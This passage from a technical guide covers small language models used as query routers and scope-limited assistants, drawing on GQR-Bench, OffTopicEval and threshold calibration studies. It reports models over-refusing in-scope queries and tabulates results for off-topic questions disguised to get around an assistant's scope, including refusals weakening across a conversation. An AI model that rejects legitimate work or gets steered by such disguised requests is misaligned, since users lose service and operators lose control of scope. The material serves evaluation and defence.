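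A rival explanation is that the strict rule for doubtful queries makes weak models reject too much. Knowing how the researchers scored answers that matched no label would help decide between the two explanations. The current GQR-Bench documentation leaves this scoring to the user, who supplies a function that takes a query and converts the model's text into a numerical label. An earlier version of the package compared predicted and correct labels as text, and its documentation has no rule for unreadable answers either. Neither paper states a rule, so it's unclear whether the researchers counted an unreadable answer as a rejection. By contrast, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* counts a reply as an error if it can't be parsed or names no category.

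If GQR-Bench also counted unreadable answers as errors, the format explanation is harder to defend. Granite, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B each rejected more than 99% of the queries they should have rejected, and under this rule each correct rejection required a valid label. Their format failures would therefore have to occur almost exclusively on in-scope queries. That could happen if, for example, a model wrote "Medical" where the software expected "healthcare", but this is a narrower claim than saying the models generally can't follow the format.

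Format failures don't easily account for the size of the changes, although they could both lower in-scope accuracy and raise rejection accuracy if unreadable answers counted as rejections. With the signature, Granite routed 90.90% of in-scope queries correctly and wrongly accepted 23.55% of the queries it should have rejected. Suppose it made the same decisions with the fixed prompt, but garbled enough domain labels to reduce its in-scope accuracy to 37.29%. About 41% of its labels would still have been readable, so it would have wrongly accepted about 9.7% of the queries it should have rejected. It actually accepted 0.25%. The same calculation for Mistral 7B and its few-shot prompt predicts 4.7%, compared with an actual 0.7%. Unless the models garbled labels much more often on out-of-scope queries, they also answered with a rejection more often under the fixed prompt.

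Other studies find format failures, but too few to support the explanation. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, telling them to give no explanations and using software to control the output. Some of the models still added explanations to as many as 10% of their answers. Granite failed on 63% of in-scope queries. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) measured how often restricting the output to valid labels turned a wrong or unreadable answer into a correct one. For Llama 3.2 3B, this happened on 2.56% of CLINC150 queries and on under 1% of the items in four other datasets. The prompts and labels differ from those in GQR-Bench, where this model failed on 82% of in-scope queries, but the model evidently doesn't often give a correct label in an unreadable answer.

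The strict rule alone doesn't make a model reject too much, which weakens the rival explanation. Granite routed 91% of in-scope queries correctly with the signature, which contains the rule twice, and Llama 3.1 8B routed 96% correctly with the same rule in the 2025 prompt. The rule could still cause too many rejections when combined with a weak model or an unhelpful layout. For Llama 3.2 3B, a real bias toward rejecting seems the more likely cause. For Granite, the large effect of a change in layout suggests that format was partly responsible.

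An operator with an overcautious model can settle the question with three short runs:

1. Keep the prompt and save the model's raw answers to a few hundred in-scope queries. Count the correct labels, wrong domains, reject labels, near misses such as "Medical" and answers that are none of these. If most of the failures are valid reject labels, the format isn't the problem.
2. Restrict the output to the four labels and repeat the run. If in-scope accuracy rises sharply, format failures were responsible.
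3. Leave the restriction on and replace the strict rule with a neutral one, such as "choose ood if none of the three domains fits". A further rise is the effect of the rule.

Each run should also include queries that the model ought to reject. If the software has been counting unreadable answers as rejections, fixing the format will probably lower rejection accuracy, because some of the rejections counted as correct were only unreadable answers.

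### Restricting the answer to the labels

Constrained decoding makes format failures impossible. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one the software rules out every token that couldn't continue an allowed label. If $Z_t$ is the share of probability on the tokens that remain at step $t$, the probability of an allowed answer $y$ to a query $q$ becomes

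$$P_C(y \mid q) = \frac{P(y \mid q)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so the probability of an allowed answer never falls. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) uses this to show that the restriction doesn't lower expected accuracy as long as the correct answer is allowed.

The restriction doesn't change which label is most probable, though. Suppose each label is a single token, and the model gives "law" a probability of 5%, "ood" 15%, and the beginnings of explanations the other 80%. After the restriction, "law" has 25% and "ood" has 75%, so the tenant gets a correctly formatted refusal.

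The mathematical guarantee also holds only if the software would otherwise have accepted nothing but exact labels. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, restricting Llama 3.2 1B to plain-text labels corrected its answers to 1.66% of Banking77 queries but made correct answers wrong for 11.59%. The restriction doesn't change a model's most probable answer if that answer is already an exact label, so the lost answers presumably had extra text or different formatting that the researchers' software could handle. Gemma 4 E2B gained 0.31% and lost 2.78% on CLINC150, while the larger Gemma 4 E4B barely changed on any dataset. The restriction therefore doesn't necessarily help the smallest models, even though they have the most trouble with formats.

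Labels that begin with the same word can cause another problem. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that working token by token can distort a model's choices. For example, a router with the labels "family law", "family medicine" and "counselling" may begin with "family" because it was about to write "family therapist". It must then choose between law and medicine, even though "counselling" fits better. With a handful of labels, the operator can avoid this by giving each one a different first word, or by calculating the probability of every complete label and picking the highest.

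The effect of constrained decoding on speed varies between studies. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used small models to answer database queries. On two queries that effectively sort items into five classes, constrained decoding raised quality by 0.05 and 0.04. It increased the latency of Gemma 4 E2B by 0.06 seconds and reduced that of Gemma 4 E4B by 0.20 seconds. But in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), constrained decoding made small models 3.6 to 8.2 times slower on school mathematics problems, and an optimized prompt produced more answers that were both correct and usable. The software has to check every token, and a routing label has far fewer tokens than a mathematics solution, so the database results are probably the better guide for a gatekeeper.

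*When Correct Isn't Usable* also shows how much a prompt alone can improve formatting. None of GPT-4o's answers to the mathematics problems were usable with a plain prompt, but 95.2% were correct and in the right format with an optimized one. Format failure affects even large models, but it is one of the easier problems to diagnose and repair.

### Fine-tuning as an alternative

If neither a new prompt nor restricted output works, an operator can train the model on the routing task. Šléher and colleagues propose using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They expect it to make compact models stick to the allowed labels more reliably, but they haven't tested it.

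The output format still matters after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to write labels in three formats. On a dataset with one label per item, the F-measure was 0.753 with single letters, 0.785 with full label names and 0.850 with JSON. On a dataset with several labels per item, the corresponding scores were 0.262, 0.277 and 0.838, because the software often couldn't read the first two formats and counted unreadable answers as wrong. Each result comes from one run, so the differences on the first dataset may be partly chance. The paper's other method avoids parsing text by adding an output layer that gives a probability for each label.

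A more serious difficulty for a gatekeeper is the lack of examples to reject. A language model fine-tuned only on in-scope queries could accept almost everything, as the BERT models did, including queries it would have rejected before fine-tuning. An operator who fine-tunes should therefore collect or generate out-of-scope and unsafe queries for training, and test on kinds that are not in the training set. If the only problem is unreadable output, constrained decoding is much less work than fine-tuning.

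### What a longer prompt costs in time

Šléher and colleagues attribute the slower responses under optimized prompts, 50 to 280 milliseconds per query, to the prompts' length. But length can't be the whole reason, because the bare signature contains no examples and took about as long as the other two strategies. DSPy's layout probably also slows responses because it makes the model write field markers around the label, and a model takes longer to write a token than to read one.

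An operator could therefore use DSPy to find good examples, then copy them into a plain template that asks for a single word. This may recover much of the lost time, but the operator would need to test accuracy again with the new layout, because a change of layout can matter a lot, as it did with Granite.

### Tuning a prompt without giving up rejections

1. Before changing anything, set a minimum for rejection accuracy, both overall and for each kind of query that would do real harm. Otherwise, a large gain in routing can hide a loss like Granite's on general-knowledge questions.

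2. Collect a tuning set with a few hundred in-scope queries and a few hundred to reject, including near-scope and unsafe ones. Keep it separate from the final test set. Thirty queries are enough to find out whether a prompt works at all, but not to choose between two that do.

3. Decide how the software will treat an unreadable answer, and count such answers separately. Try restricting the output to the labels, and keep the restriction if it helps on the tuning set.

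4. Write the prompt with ordinary words as labels, a line on what each specialist covers and a few borderline cases. Compare a strict rule for doubtful queries with a neutral one. This is the cheapest way to make a router more or less cautious, and it adds almost nothing to the prompt's length.

5. Add examples only if the router still refuses too much or confuses two specialists. Include queries to reject among them, especially near-scope ones. A legal question labelled "law" next to a question about choosing a law school labelled "none of these" demonstrates the boundary, which six ordinary legal, financial and medical questions don't.

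6. When using an automatic search, supply a separate validation set, because DSPy otherwise scores prompts on the training queries. The search returns the prompt with the highest average score, so the mix of queries decides how it trades routing against rejection. DSPy also keeps every candidate with its score on each query. An operator can use these to calculate both accuracies for each prompt, discard those below the minimum for rejection and choose the best router among the rest.

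7. Run the old and new prompts on the same queries and read the ones whose outcome changed. Suppose the new prompt lets through 15 queries that the old one rejected, and rejects three that the old one let through. If the prompts were equally good at rejecting, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Reading the 15 will also show whether they are harmless questions about chicken or requests for fraudulent brochures.

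8. Run the chosen prompt once on the final test set, with the real hardware and load. Keep the old prompt if the new one misses a minimum, as an operator with Qwen3.5 2B should have done. Repeat the test whenever the model changes, because a prompt that suits one model can ruin another.

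## Letting the assistant refuse off-topic queries by itself

Instead of using a gatekeeper, an operator can write the scope into the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's query. The assistant then answers in-scope queries and refuses the rest. This adds no extra model or delay, which suits a service with a single assistant. But it doesn't replace routing, because a law specialist that refuses a question about painkillers doesn't pass it on to the healthcare specialist.

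Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well assistants follow such instructions in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, each with a narrow job. BankHelper, for example, explains how to check a balance or activate a card. Its prompt is about a page long. It describes the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, and how to resist manipulation, and it includes a fixed sentence for refusals and sample exchanges.

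Each assistant received three kinds of query, in English, Chinese and Hindi:

- 50 in-scope questions per language, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked.
- 3,351 direct off-topic questions per language from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to virology. All 21 assistants got the same ones.
- The same 3,351 questions in disguise, reworded for each assistant to look like requests it is meant to handle.

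The score is again a harmonic mean, this time of two rates. The first is the share of in-scope questions the assistant accepts. The second is the average of its refusal rates for direct and disguised questions.

An assistant scores only 66.7 if it accepts every in-scope question and refuses every direct off-topic question but none of the disguised ones. An assistant that scores near 70 may therefore handle direct off-topic questions almost perfectly. The disguised questions are deliberate attempts to get around the scope, so they matter most to a service that expects such attempts.

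The direct questions are mostly far-scope, but some may be wrongly labeled as off-topic. A small model checked each question against one randomly chosen assistant, but all 21 assistants were then expected to refuse it. MMLU includes nutrition and accounting, so a few questions may be in scope for an assistant they were never checked against.

### Results in English

These are the results for the smaller models and the larger Qwen3 models, without written reasoning before the answer:

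| Model | In-scope accepted | Direct off-topic refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 67.24 | 35.06 | 40.95 | 48.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 74.95 | 70.09 | 5.99 | 50.47 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 73.83 | 36.69 | 2.20 | 30.78 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.62 | 18.53 | 0.95 | 17.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.48 | 59.57 | 9.10 | 50.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.52 | 98.96 | 45.95 | 79.28 |
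| Qwen3 14B | 95.90 | 98.64 | 16.35 | 71.89 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.29 | 96.52 | 17.49 | 71.61 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |

Llama 3.1 8B refused only five of the 1,050 in-scope questions, but it also answered about three quarters of the direct off-topic ones.

The Qwen3 scores don't rise steadily with size, and the 8B model beats even the 235B one, mainly because of the disguised questions. Without them, the harmonic means from 0.6B to 235B would be 49, 30, 74, 93, 97, 96 and 99. Qwen3 8B leads because it refuses nearly half of the disguised questions, but it also refuses 12% of the in-scope ones, compared with 4% for the 14B model. A service with mostly honest users would be better off with the 14B model, despite its lower score.

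The test isn't impossible. Two large commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both scored above 97.

Lei and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 models get worse at refusing when they reason before answering, but the effect depends on the model. At five sizes (0.6B, 1.7B, 8B, 14B and 32B), the same model can answer with or without reasoning, and turning reasoning on lowered the score by 14 to 37 points. At 4B and 30B, the developer offers separate versions for reasoning and for direct answers. The reasoning versions scored much higher, 78.74 against 50.92 at 4B and 88.64 against 65.10 at 30B. However, the 4B reasoning version accepted 89% of in-scope questions, compared with 98% for the direct version.

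### Chinese and Hindi

Several of the published Chinese and Hindi scores don't match the formula. Lei and colleagues report that Gemma 3 12B's score collapses to 13.90 in Chinese and 18.88 in Hindi, but its acceptance and refusal rates give 38.9 and 54.5, compared with 39.5 in English, so it doesn't collapse. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B, 26.6 in Chinese and 19.7 in Hindi, are correct and about as bad as in English.

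Some of the Qwen3 results are also suspiciously similar across languages. Without reasoning, each of the five models that can switch reasoning on or off refused the same share of direct questions in all three languages, to within about 0.1 percentage points. With reasoning, the 8B model's rate ranged from 43% to 68% across them. A mix-up of test files would explain the near-identical figures, so they are poor evidence that these models refuse equally well in every language.

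### What the system prompt and training can change

Lei and colleagues also split the system prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. With four parts, Llama 3.3 70B refused 33% of the direct off-topic questions. Adding the fifth part raised the refusal rate to 73% and the sixth raised it to 85%, but with all eight parts the rate fell to 71%. Phi-4 and Qwen3 30B also improved by more than 20 points with the fifth part.

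If the parts follow the headings in the published prompts, the fifth contains the rules for resisting manipulation. These rules also require the assistant to stay strictly within its scope, which may be why they help with undisguised questions. Mistral 24B accepted 91% of in-scope questions with one part and 72% with all eight. Lei and colleagues say that longer prompts had little effect on in-scope acceptance, which is roughly true for Llama 3.3 70B but not for Mistral.

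A short system prompt did poorly with smaller models too. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) tested one that lists the permitted tasks and gives a sentence for refusing everything else. In a test with classification and text-generation tasks, Mistral 7B with this prompt refused 10% of the permitted requests but only 42% of requests from unrelated datasets. After training with Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted requests, it refused 79% of the unrelated requests and no more of the permitted ones than before.

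Yunis and colleagues got the best results from ordinary fine-tuning when the training data included many kinds of request to refuse. But when Lei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 2,000 questions from ten assistant scenarios, half in scope and half not, its refusal rate on direct off-topic questions fell from 60% to 3%. One difference is that Yunis and colleagues trained each model for a fixed scope, while Lei and colleagues wanted one model to follow whatever scope its system prompt described. Training for a fixed scope is probably easier, and it is the task an operator with a single, stable assistant faces.

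Yunis and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the assistant's internal activations to accept or reject each request before the assistant wrote anything. This worked well across their tests, although it sometimes refused too many permitted requests. The method doesn't need a second language model, but it does need examples of requests to reject and access to the activations.

### Two reminders after the query

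Lei and colleagues suspected that a user's query makes the assistant less likely to follow its instructions because the query comes last. They tried adding one of two reminders after it. One has the assistant restate the query in its simplest form before deciding whether to respond, and the other restates the policy by referring the assistant back to its system prompt.

Each cell gives the share of in-scope questions accepted, then the shares of direct and disguised off-topic questions refused, all in English:

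| Model | No reminder | Restating the query | Restating the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 / 69.73 / 4.21 | 91.43 / 96.54 / 37.09 | 98.29 / 98.40 / 85.43 |
| Qwen3 30B | 84.57 / 81.89 / 23.95 | 88.57 / 82.71 / 73.26 | 86.19 / 99.77 / 96.80 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 / 99.91 / 76.44 | 76.26 / 99.88 / 89.36 | 79.65 / 99.99 / 99.27 |
| Phi-4 | 95.14 / 83.74 / 27.75 | 90.76 / 97.90 / 75.10 | 84.38 / 98.78 / 80.03 |
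| Gemma 3 27B | 73.71 / 94.22 / 18.21 | 92.66 / 63.79 / 19.46 | 37.14 / 97.42 / 69.30 |

Restating the policy raised Llama 3.3 70B's score, calculated from these rates, from 53.9 to 95.0 and Qwen3 30B's from 65.1 to 91.8. Restating the query instead raised them to 77.2 and 82.9. Phi-4 gained slightly more from restating the query, scoring 88.6 compared with 86.8 for the policy, and it also kept more of its in-scope acceptance that way. Both reminders lowered the score of Gemma 3 27B, which refused 63% of in-scope questions after the policy reminder.

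A reminder that works in one language can also fail in another. Restating the policy raised Mistral 24B's in-scope acceptance in English but cut it from 67% to 19% in Hindi.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* offers a way to tell whether a reminder makes an assistant better at recognizing off-topic questions or only quicker to refuse. In that study, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the same safe and unsafe requests under many system prompts. They measured how well each model separated the two kinds with

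$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of unsafe requests refused, $F$ is the share of safe requests refused, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A $d'$ of zero means that the model refuses both kinds equally often. As the prompts became more explicit, the models refused more readily, but the average $d'$ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41.

The same calculation for in-scope and disguised questions gives a different result for Llama 3.3 70B. Restating the policy raised its $d'$ from 0.94 to 3.17, so it became much better at telling the two kinds apart. For Gemma 3 27B, $d'$ rose only from −0.27 to 0.18. Gemma mostly became more likely to refuse both kinds, as Gupta and Tanwisuth's system prompts would suggest.

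It's unclear which part of the reminders helps. Both also tell the assistant to begin with an explicit yes or no on whether it will respond, which turns the start of its answer into a classification. Lei and colleagues didn't test this instruction alone. They also didn't try either reminder on an open-weight model under 14 billion parameters, so there is no direct evidence that one would help Llama 3.1 8B.

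### Refusals during a conversation

An assistant usually sees the whole conversation, and answering one off-topic question can make it more likely to answer the next. Lei and colleagues tested this with an assistant for employees' questions about pay and leave. They first asked each model a disguised off-topic question that it had previously answered, then asked direct off-topic questions. Llama 3.3 70B refused only 53% of the direct questions, down from nearly 100%. Phi-4's refusal rate fell from 88% to 59%, while the rates for Mistral 24B and Gemma 3 27B hardly changed.

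Earlier queries can't influence a gatekeeper that receives only the latest one, but without them it lacks the context to classify a follow-up such as "And for a child?", which could be about a medicine dose or a serving of roast chicken. An operator who gives the gatekeeper earlier turns to solve this problem should also test it on whole conversations.

### The same models as classifiers

Small models tend to fail in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. On GQR-Bench, where they choose a label, many reject too much. In OffTopicEval, where they write the answer, most accept too much. The figures below come from models with the same name and size in both, though the exact versions may differ:

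| Model | GQR-Bench: in-scope accuracy | GQR-Bench: rejection accuracy | Assistant: in-scope accepted | Assistant: direct off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.66 | 88.00 | 99.52 | 25.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.99 | 96.62 | 98.48 | 59.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.46 | 98.40 | 87.52 | 98.96 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.56 | 96.60 | 93.33 | 39.37 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.19 | 95.87 | 95.90 | 98.64 |
| Phi-4 | 96.03 | 90.98 | 95.14 | 83.74 |

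Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.67 as a classifier and 23.84 as an assistant. Leaving out the disguised questions, which have no equivalent in GQR-Bench, would raise its assistant score only to 40.6. Qwen3 4B is overcautious as a classifier, but as an assistant it answers 40% of the direct off-topic questions. Qwen3 8B and 14B, however, behave much the same in both roles.

A plausible explanation is that developers train assistants to be helpful, so they answer by default and the system prompt has to make them refuse. For a classifier, the rejection label is one of the permitted answers, and the GQR-Bench prompts also tell the model to choose it when in doubt.

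But the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to establish this. Most of the queries to reject in GQR-Bench are hateful or offensive posts, while those in OffTopicEval are exam questions. GQR-Bench has three broad domains, while each OffTopicEval assistant has one narrow job, so a question about contract law belongs to the law specialist in GQR-Bench but is off-topic for BankHelper. The prompts differ in length and wording. The 2026 GQR-Bench study always used the model's most probable token, while Lei and colleagues allowed some randomness. GQR-Bench also counts an in-scope query as correct only if it gets the right label, while OffTopicEval accepts any answer that isn't a refusal, even a wrong one.

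The harmless questions in GQR-Bench allow a slightly closer comparison. As a classifier, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 91% of the general-knowledge questions but only 46% of the machine-learning ones. Both figures are well above the 25% it rejected as an assistant, so the abusive posts in GQR-Bench can't explain the whole gap, though the differences in scope and prompt still might.

A controlled comparison would keep each model's version, the scope description, the queries and the decoding settings the same. Each model would handle every query in three ways: returning only "accept" or "reject", answering or refusing directly, and writing its decision before answering. Comparing the first two would show the effect of classifying separately, and the third would show whether writing the decision first is enough to get the same effect. The queries should include ordinary off-topic, near-scope and disguised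 ones, along with enough in-scope ones to measure false rejections. The researchers would also need a single rule for judging refusals, because an assistant can decline a question and then answer part of it.

An operator can run this on a single assistant with a few hundred queries. It is worth doing before relying on the system prompt alone with a model like Llama 3.1 8B. The same applies to newer small models such as Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5 4B, which did well as classifiers but Lei and colleagues didn't test as assistants.

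## Setting a confidence threshold for rejection

Rewording a prompt makes a router more or less cautious, but by an amount that is hard to predict. A rejection threshold gives finer control if the router produces a number with each decision. The router gives query $q$ a score $s_i(q)$ for each domain $i$, picks the domain with the highest score, and rejects the query if even that score is below the threshold $\tau$:

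$$f(q) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_i s_i(q) & \text{if } \max_i s_i(q) \ge \tau \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A higher threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so in-scope accuracy can't rise and rejection accuracy can't fall. Some misroutes also become false rejections, which leaves in-scope accuracy unchanged.

### Why independent scores suit rejection better

For this rule to work, all the scores have to be low when a query fits no domain. Scores from a sigmoid, which converts each raw output of the classifier separately, can all be low, but softmax scores can't because they add up to 1. Suppose a classifier produces these raw outputs:

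| Query | Law | Finance | Healthcare | Top softmax score | Top sigmoid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The withheld deposit | 4 | −3 | −4 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| The roast chicken | −9 | −10 | −2 | 0.999 | 0.12 |

In both rows the best domain leads the next by 7, so the softmax scores a good match about as high as the least bad of three poor ones. With sigmoid scores, any threshold between 0.12 and 0.98 separates the two queries. In 2025, Šléher and colleagues trained WideMLP with independent scores to avoid the overconfident mistakes that a softmax causes. Independent scores can still be too high for unfamiliar queries, as they were with the fine-tuned BERT models.

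WideMLP uses one threshold for all three domains, because earlier research found that thresholds fitted to each class did no better than a well-chosen common one. An operator might still set a lower threshold for healthcare if refusing a medical question does more harm than refusing a financial one.

### Getting a score from a language model

An operator can usually read the probability a language model assigns to each label, as well as the label it writes. The software multiplies the probabilities of a label's tokens, then divides by the sum of these products over all allowed labels.

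This is a softmax over labels, so the list needs a reject label for queries that fit no domain, and the operator can set the threshold on that label. Suppose an overcautious model gives the tenant's question 40% for law and 60% for the reject label. A router that takes the top label rejects the question, but one that rejects only when the reject label reaches 80% sends it to the law specialist. Both GQR-Bench studies scored only the labels that the language models wrote, so it is unclear how much a threshold would help models such as Granite 4 Tiny.

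The alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence. This works through any text interface, but the numbers are often uninformative. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they cluster near the top of the range regardless of how well the model performs.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to combine the two methods. The model begins its confidence with "0.", and the software reads the probability $P(d)$ of each possible next digit instead of only the digit that the model writes:

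$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If the model assigns 70% probability to the digit 9 and 30% to the digit 6, the confidence is 0.86. Two queries for which the model would write 0.9 can therefore get different scores.

Studies disagree about whether label probabilities or written confidence work better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the better method can depend on how researchers measure performance, even for the same answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. An operator who can read label probabilities should try both on the service's own queries.

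### What a stricter threshold costs

The best threshold depends on how many queries the router should reject and on how much harm each error does. The 2025 study gives results for WideMLP at three thresholds:

| Threshold | In-scope accuracy | Rejection accuracy | GQR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93.67 | 73.33 | 82.26 |
| 0.90 | 90.91 | 80.39 | 85.33 |
| 0.99 | 84.49 | 91.25 | 87.74 |

Suppose a service receives 10,000 queries and should reject 5% of them. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 adds about 872 errors among the 9,500 in-scope queries and prevents about 90 false acceptances among the other 500. The increase is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than about 9.7 times as harmful as an in-scope error.

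For the general case, let $\pi$ be the share of queries that the router should reject, $c_A$ the cost of a false acceptance and $c_I$ the cost of an in-scope error. With in-scope accuracy $a$ and rejection accuracy $b$, the expected cost per query is

$$L = (1-\pi)(1-a)\,c_I + \pi(1-b)\,c_A$$

Moving from a lower threshold, with accuracies $a_1$ and $b_1$, to a higher one, with $a_2$ and $b_2$, reduces this cost when

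$$\frac{c_A}{c_I} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{a_1 - a_2}{b_2 - b_1}$$

The table shows how many times as much as an in-scope error a false acceptance must cost before each step pays:

| Share of queries to reject | From 0.75 to 0.90 | From 0.90 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38.7 | 58.5 |
| 5% | 7.4 | 11.2 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

At 5%, the middle threshold is the best of the three if a false acceptance is between 7.4 and 11.2 times as bad as an in-scope error. Comparing only the 0.75 and 0.99 thresholds would miss this range.

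The threshold with the best GQR-Score can be a poor choice for a real service. If both kinds of error are equally bad and 5% of queries should be rejected, a threshold of 0.99 produces about 1,517 errors per 10,000 queries, compared with about 735 at 0.75. A threshold below 0.75 might produce even fewer. Šléher and colleagues list 0.5 among the values they tried but give no results for it.

The rejection accuracies above are averages over seven very different datasets, so the choice of threshold also depends on the kind of query to reject. On general-knowledge questions, WideMLP rejected 92.91% at a threshold of 0.75 and 99.16% at 0.99. If all 500 queries were like these, the stricter threshold would prevent only 31 false acceptances, and each would have to be 28 times as harmful as an in-scope error to justify the change. On the Slovak hate-speech posts, rejection accuracy rose from 47.34%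 to 80.60%, which lowers the required ratio to 5.2. A service whose unwanted queries are mostly general-knowledge questions therefore has little reason to use 0.99, especially since answering one does so little harm.

### A threshold for misroutes may not stop out-of-scope queries

An operator might choose a threshold by measuring how often accepted in-scope queries reach the wrong specialist. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) shows that a router with a threshold chosen this way can still accept out-of-scope queries.

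Rafe and Das mainly tested decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option without writing any text. Jev is a commercial decision model that runs on its vendor's servers, and the vendor doesn't disclose its design. Kev-9B and Nimble-9B are open models built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Rafe and Das declare no affiliation with the developers of any model tested, no competing interests and no specific grant for the work, but they had already used Jev in a study of police crash reports.

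Their routing test used 600 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150, with all 150 intents as options. They chose each model's threshold on separate data so that about 5% of the accepted in-scope queries would go to the wrong intent. The table also gives the AUROC, which here measures how well a model's top probability ranks in-scope queries above out-of-scope ones.

| Model | In-scope accuracy, no threshold | AUROC | In-scope queries accepted | Out-of-scope queries accepted |
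|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 91.3% | 0.921 | 92% | 31.0% |
| Kev-9B | 85.0% | 0.933 | 61% | 1.5% |
| Nimble-9B | 86.0% | 0.923 | 66% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, label probabilities | 91.2% | 0.932 | 87% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, written probabilities | 94.2% | 0.925 | 95% | 33.0% |

The five models rank in-scope queries above out-of-scope ones about equally well, but they accept very different shares of the out-of-scope queries because their routing accuracy differs. Jev sends 8.7% of in-scope queries to the wrong intent, so it can get near the 5% target by rejecting only the 8% it is least confident about. This low threshold lets many out-of-scope queries through. Kev-9B makes more routing mistakes, so it has to reject 39% of in-scope queries to reach the same target, and this much stricter threshold also rejects nearly all out-of-scope queries.

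The problem is more obvious with an even better classifier. Rafe and Das's DeBERTa model, fine-tuned on CLINC150, had an AUROC of 0.989 and routed 95.3% of in-scope queries correctly. It already met the 5% target, so the rule would not require it to reject any queries.

Kev-9B's low false acceptance rate therefore does not show that it recognizes out-of-scope queries better than Jev. On 10,000 queries with 5% out of scope, Kev-9B would reject about 148 more out-of-scope queries than Jev but correctly route about 2,830 fewer in-scope ones. That trade would be worthwhile only if a false acceptance were at least about 19 times as harmful as an in-scope error. The exact figures are uncertain because the 95% interval for Jev's 31.0% false acceptance rate runs from 14% to 50%.

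Adding an explicit "out of scope" option helps some models. Jev chose it for 58.5% of out-of-scope queries and only 0.3% of in-scope ones. With both the option and a threshold, its false acceptance rate fell from 31.0% to 19.5%, and it still accepted 92.5% of in-scope queries. The false acceptance rate fell from 16.5% to 3.5% for Qwen3.6 27B and from 33.0% to 17.0% for Gemma 4 31B.

Smaller models varied widely in how often they chose the option. Kev-9B chose it for 84% of out-of-scope queries, but the smaller Kev-0.8B chose it for only 11%. Qwen3 14B, a general language model asked to write its probabilities, chose it for 28%. The wording may also matter, because Rafe and Das cite another evaluation in which Jev caught 77.6% of out-of-scope queries with such an option.

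An operator should include out-of-scope queries in the tuning set when choosing the threshold, and measure false acceptances directly. A router with a reject label can have two thresholds, one for the probability of the reject label and one for the probability of the best domain.

Whether label probabilities or written ones gave a higher AUROC depended on the model. Qwen3.6 27B had an AUROC of 0.932 with label probabilities and 0.649 with written ones, at least partly because the software couldn't read many of its replies. For Gemma 4 31B, label probabilities gave a slightly lower AUROC, 0.902 against 0.925. Gemma's label probability for the top label was at least 0.999 on 96% of in-scope queries, which leaves little range for setting a threshold. At the 5% target, Gemma accepted 65.5% of out-of-scope queries with label probabilities.

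### Calibration in small models

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that 90% of the decisions with a score of 0.9 are correct. With calibrated scores, an operator could set the threshold from costs alone. Let $p$ be the probability that a query is in scope, and ignore misroutes. Accepting the query has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_A$ and rejecting it has an expected cost of $p\,c_I$, so the router should accept when

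$$p > \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_I}$$

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance costs 9.7 times as much, it is 0.91.

At a threshold of 0.99, about 99.5% of the queries that WideMLP accepts are in scope if 5% of traffic should be rejected, but the share is about 91% if half should be rejected. The threshold therefore can't be read as the probability that an accepted query is in scope, because calibration depends on the traffic as well as on the model.

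The confidence that small models state is usually poorly calibrated. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, asking each for an answer and a confidence on multiple-choice questions. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which has wrong answers that match common misconceptions. The median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy rose toward this constant level of confidence, and only slightly because they became more cautious.

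An operator can correct the scores using labeled examples. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the confidence by a constant $T$, and Platt scaling multiplies them by a constant and then adds another:

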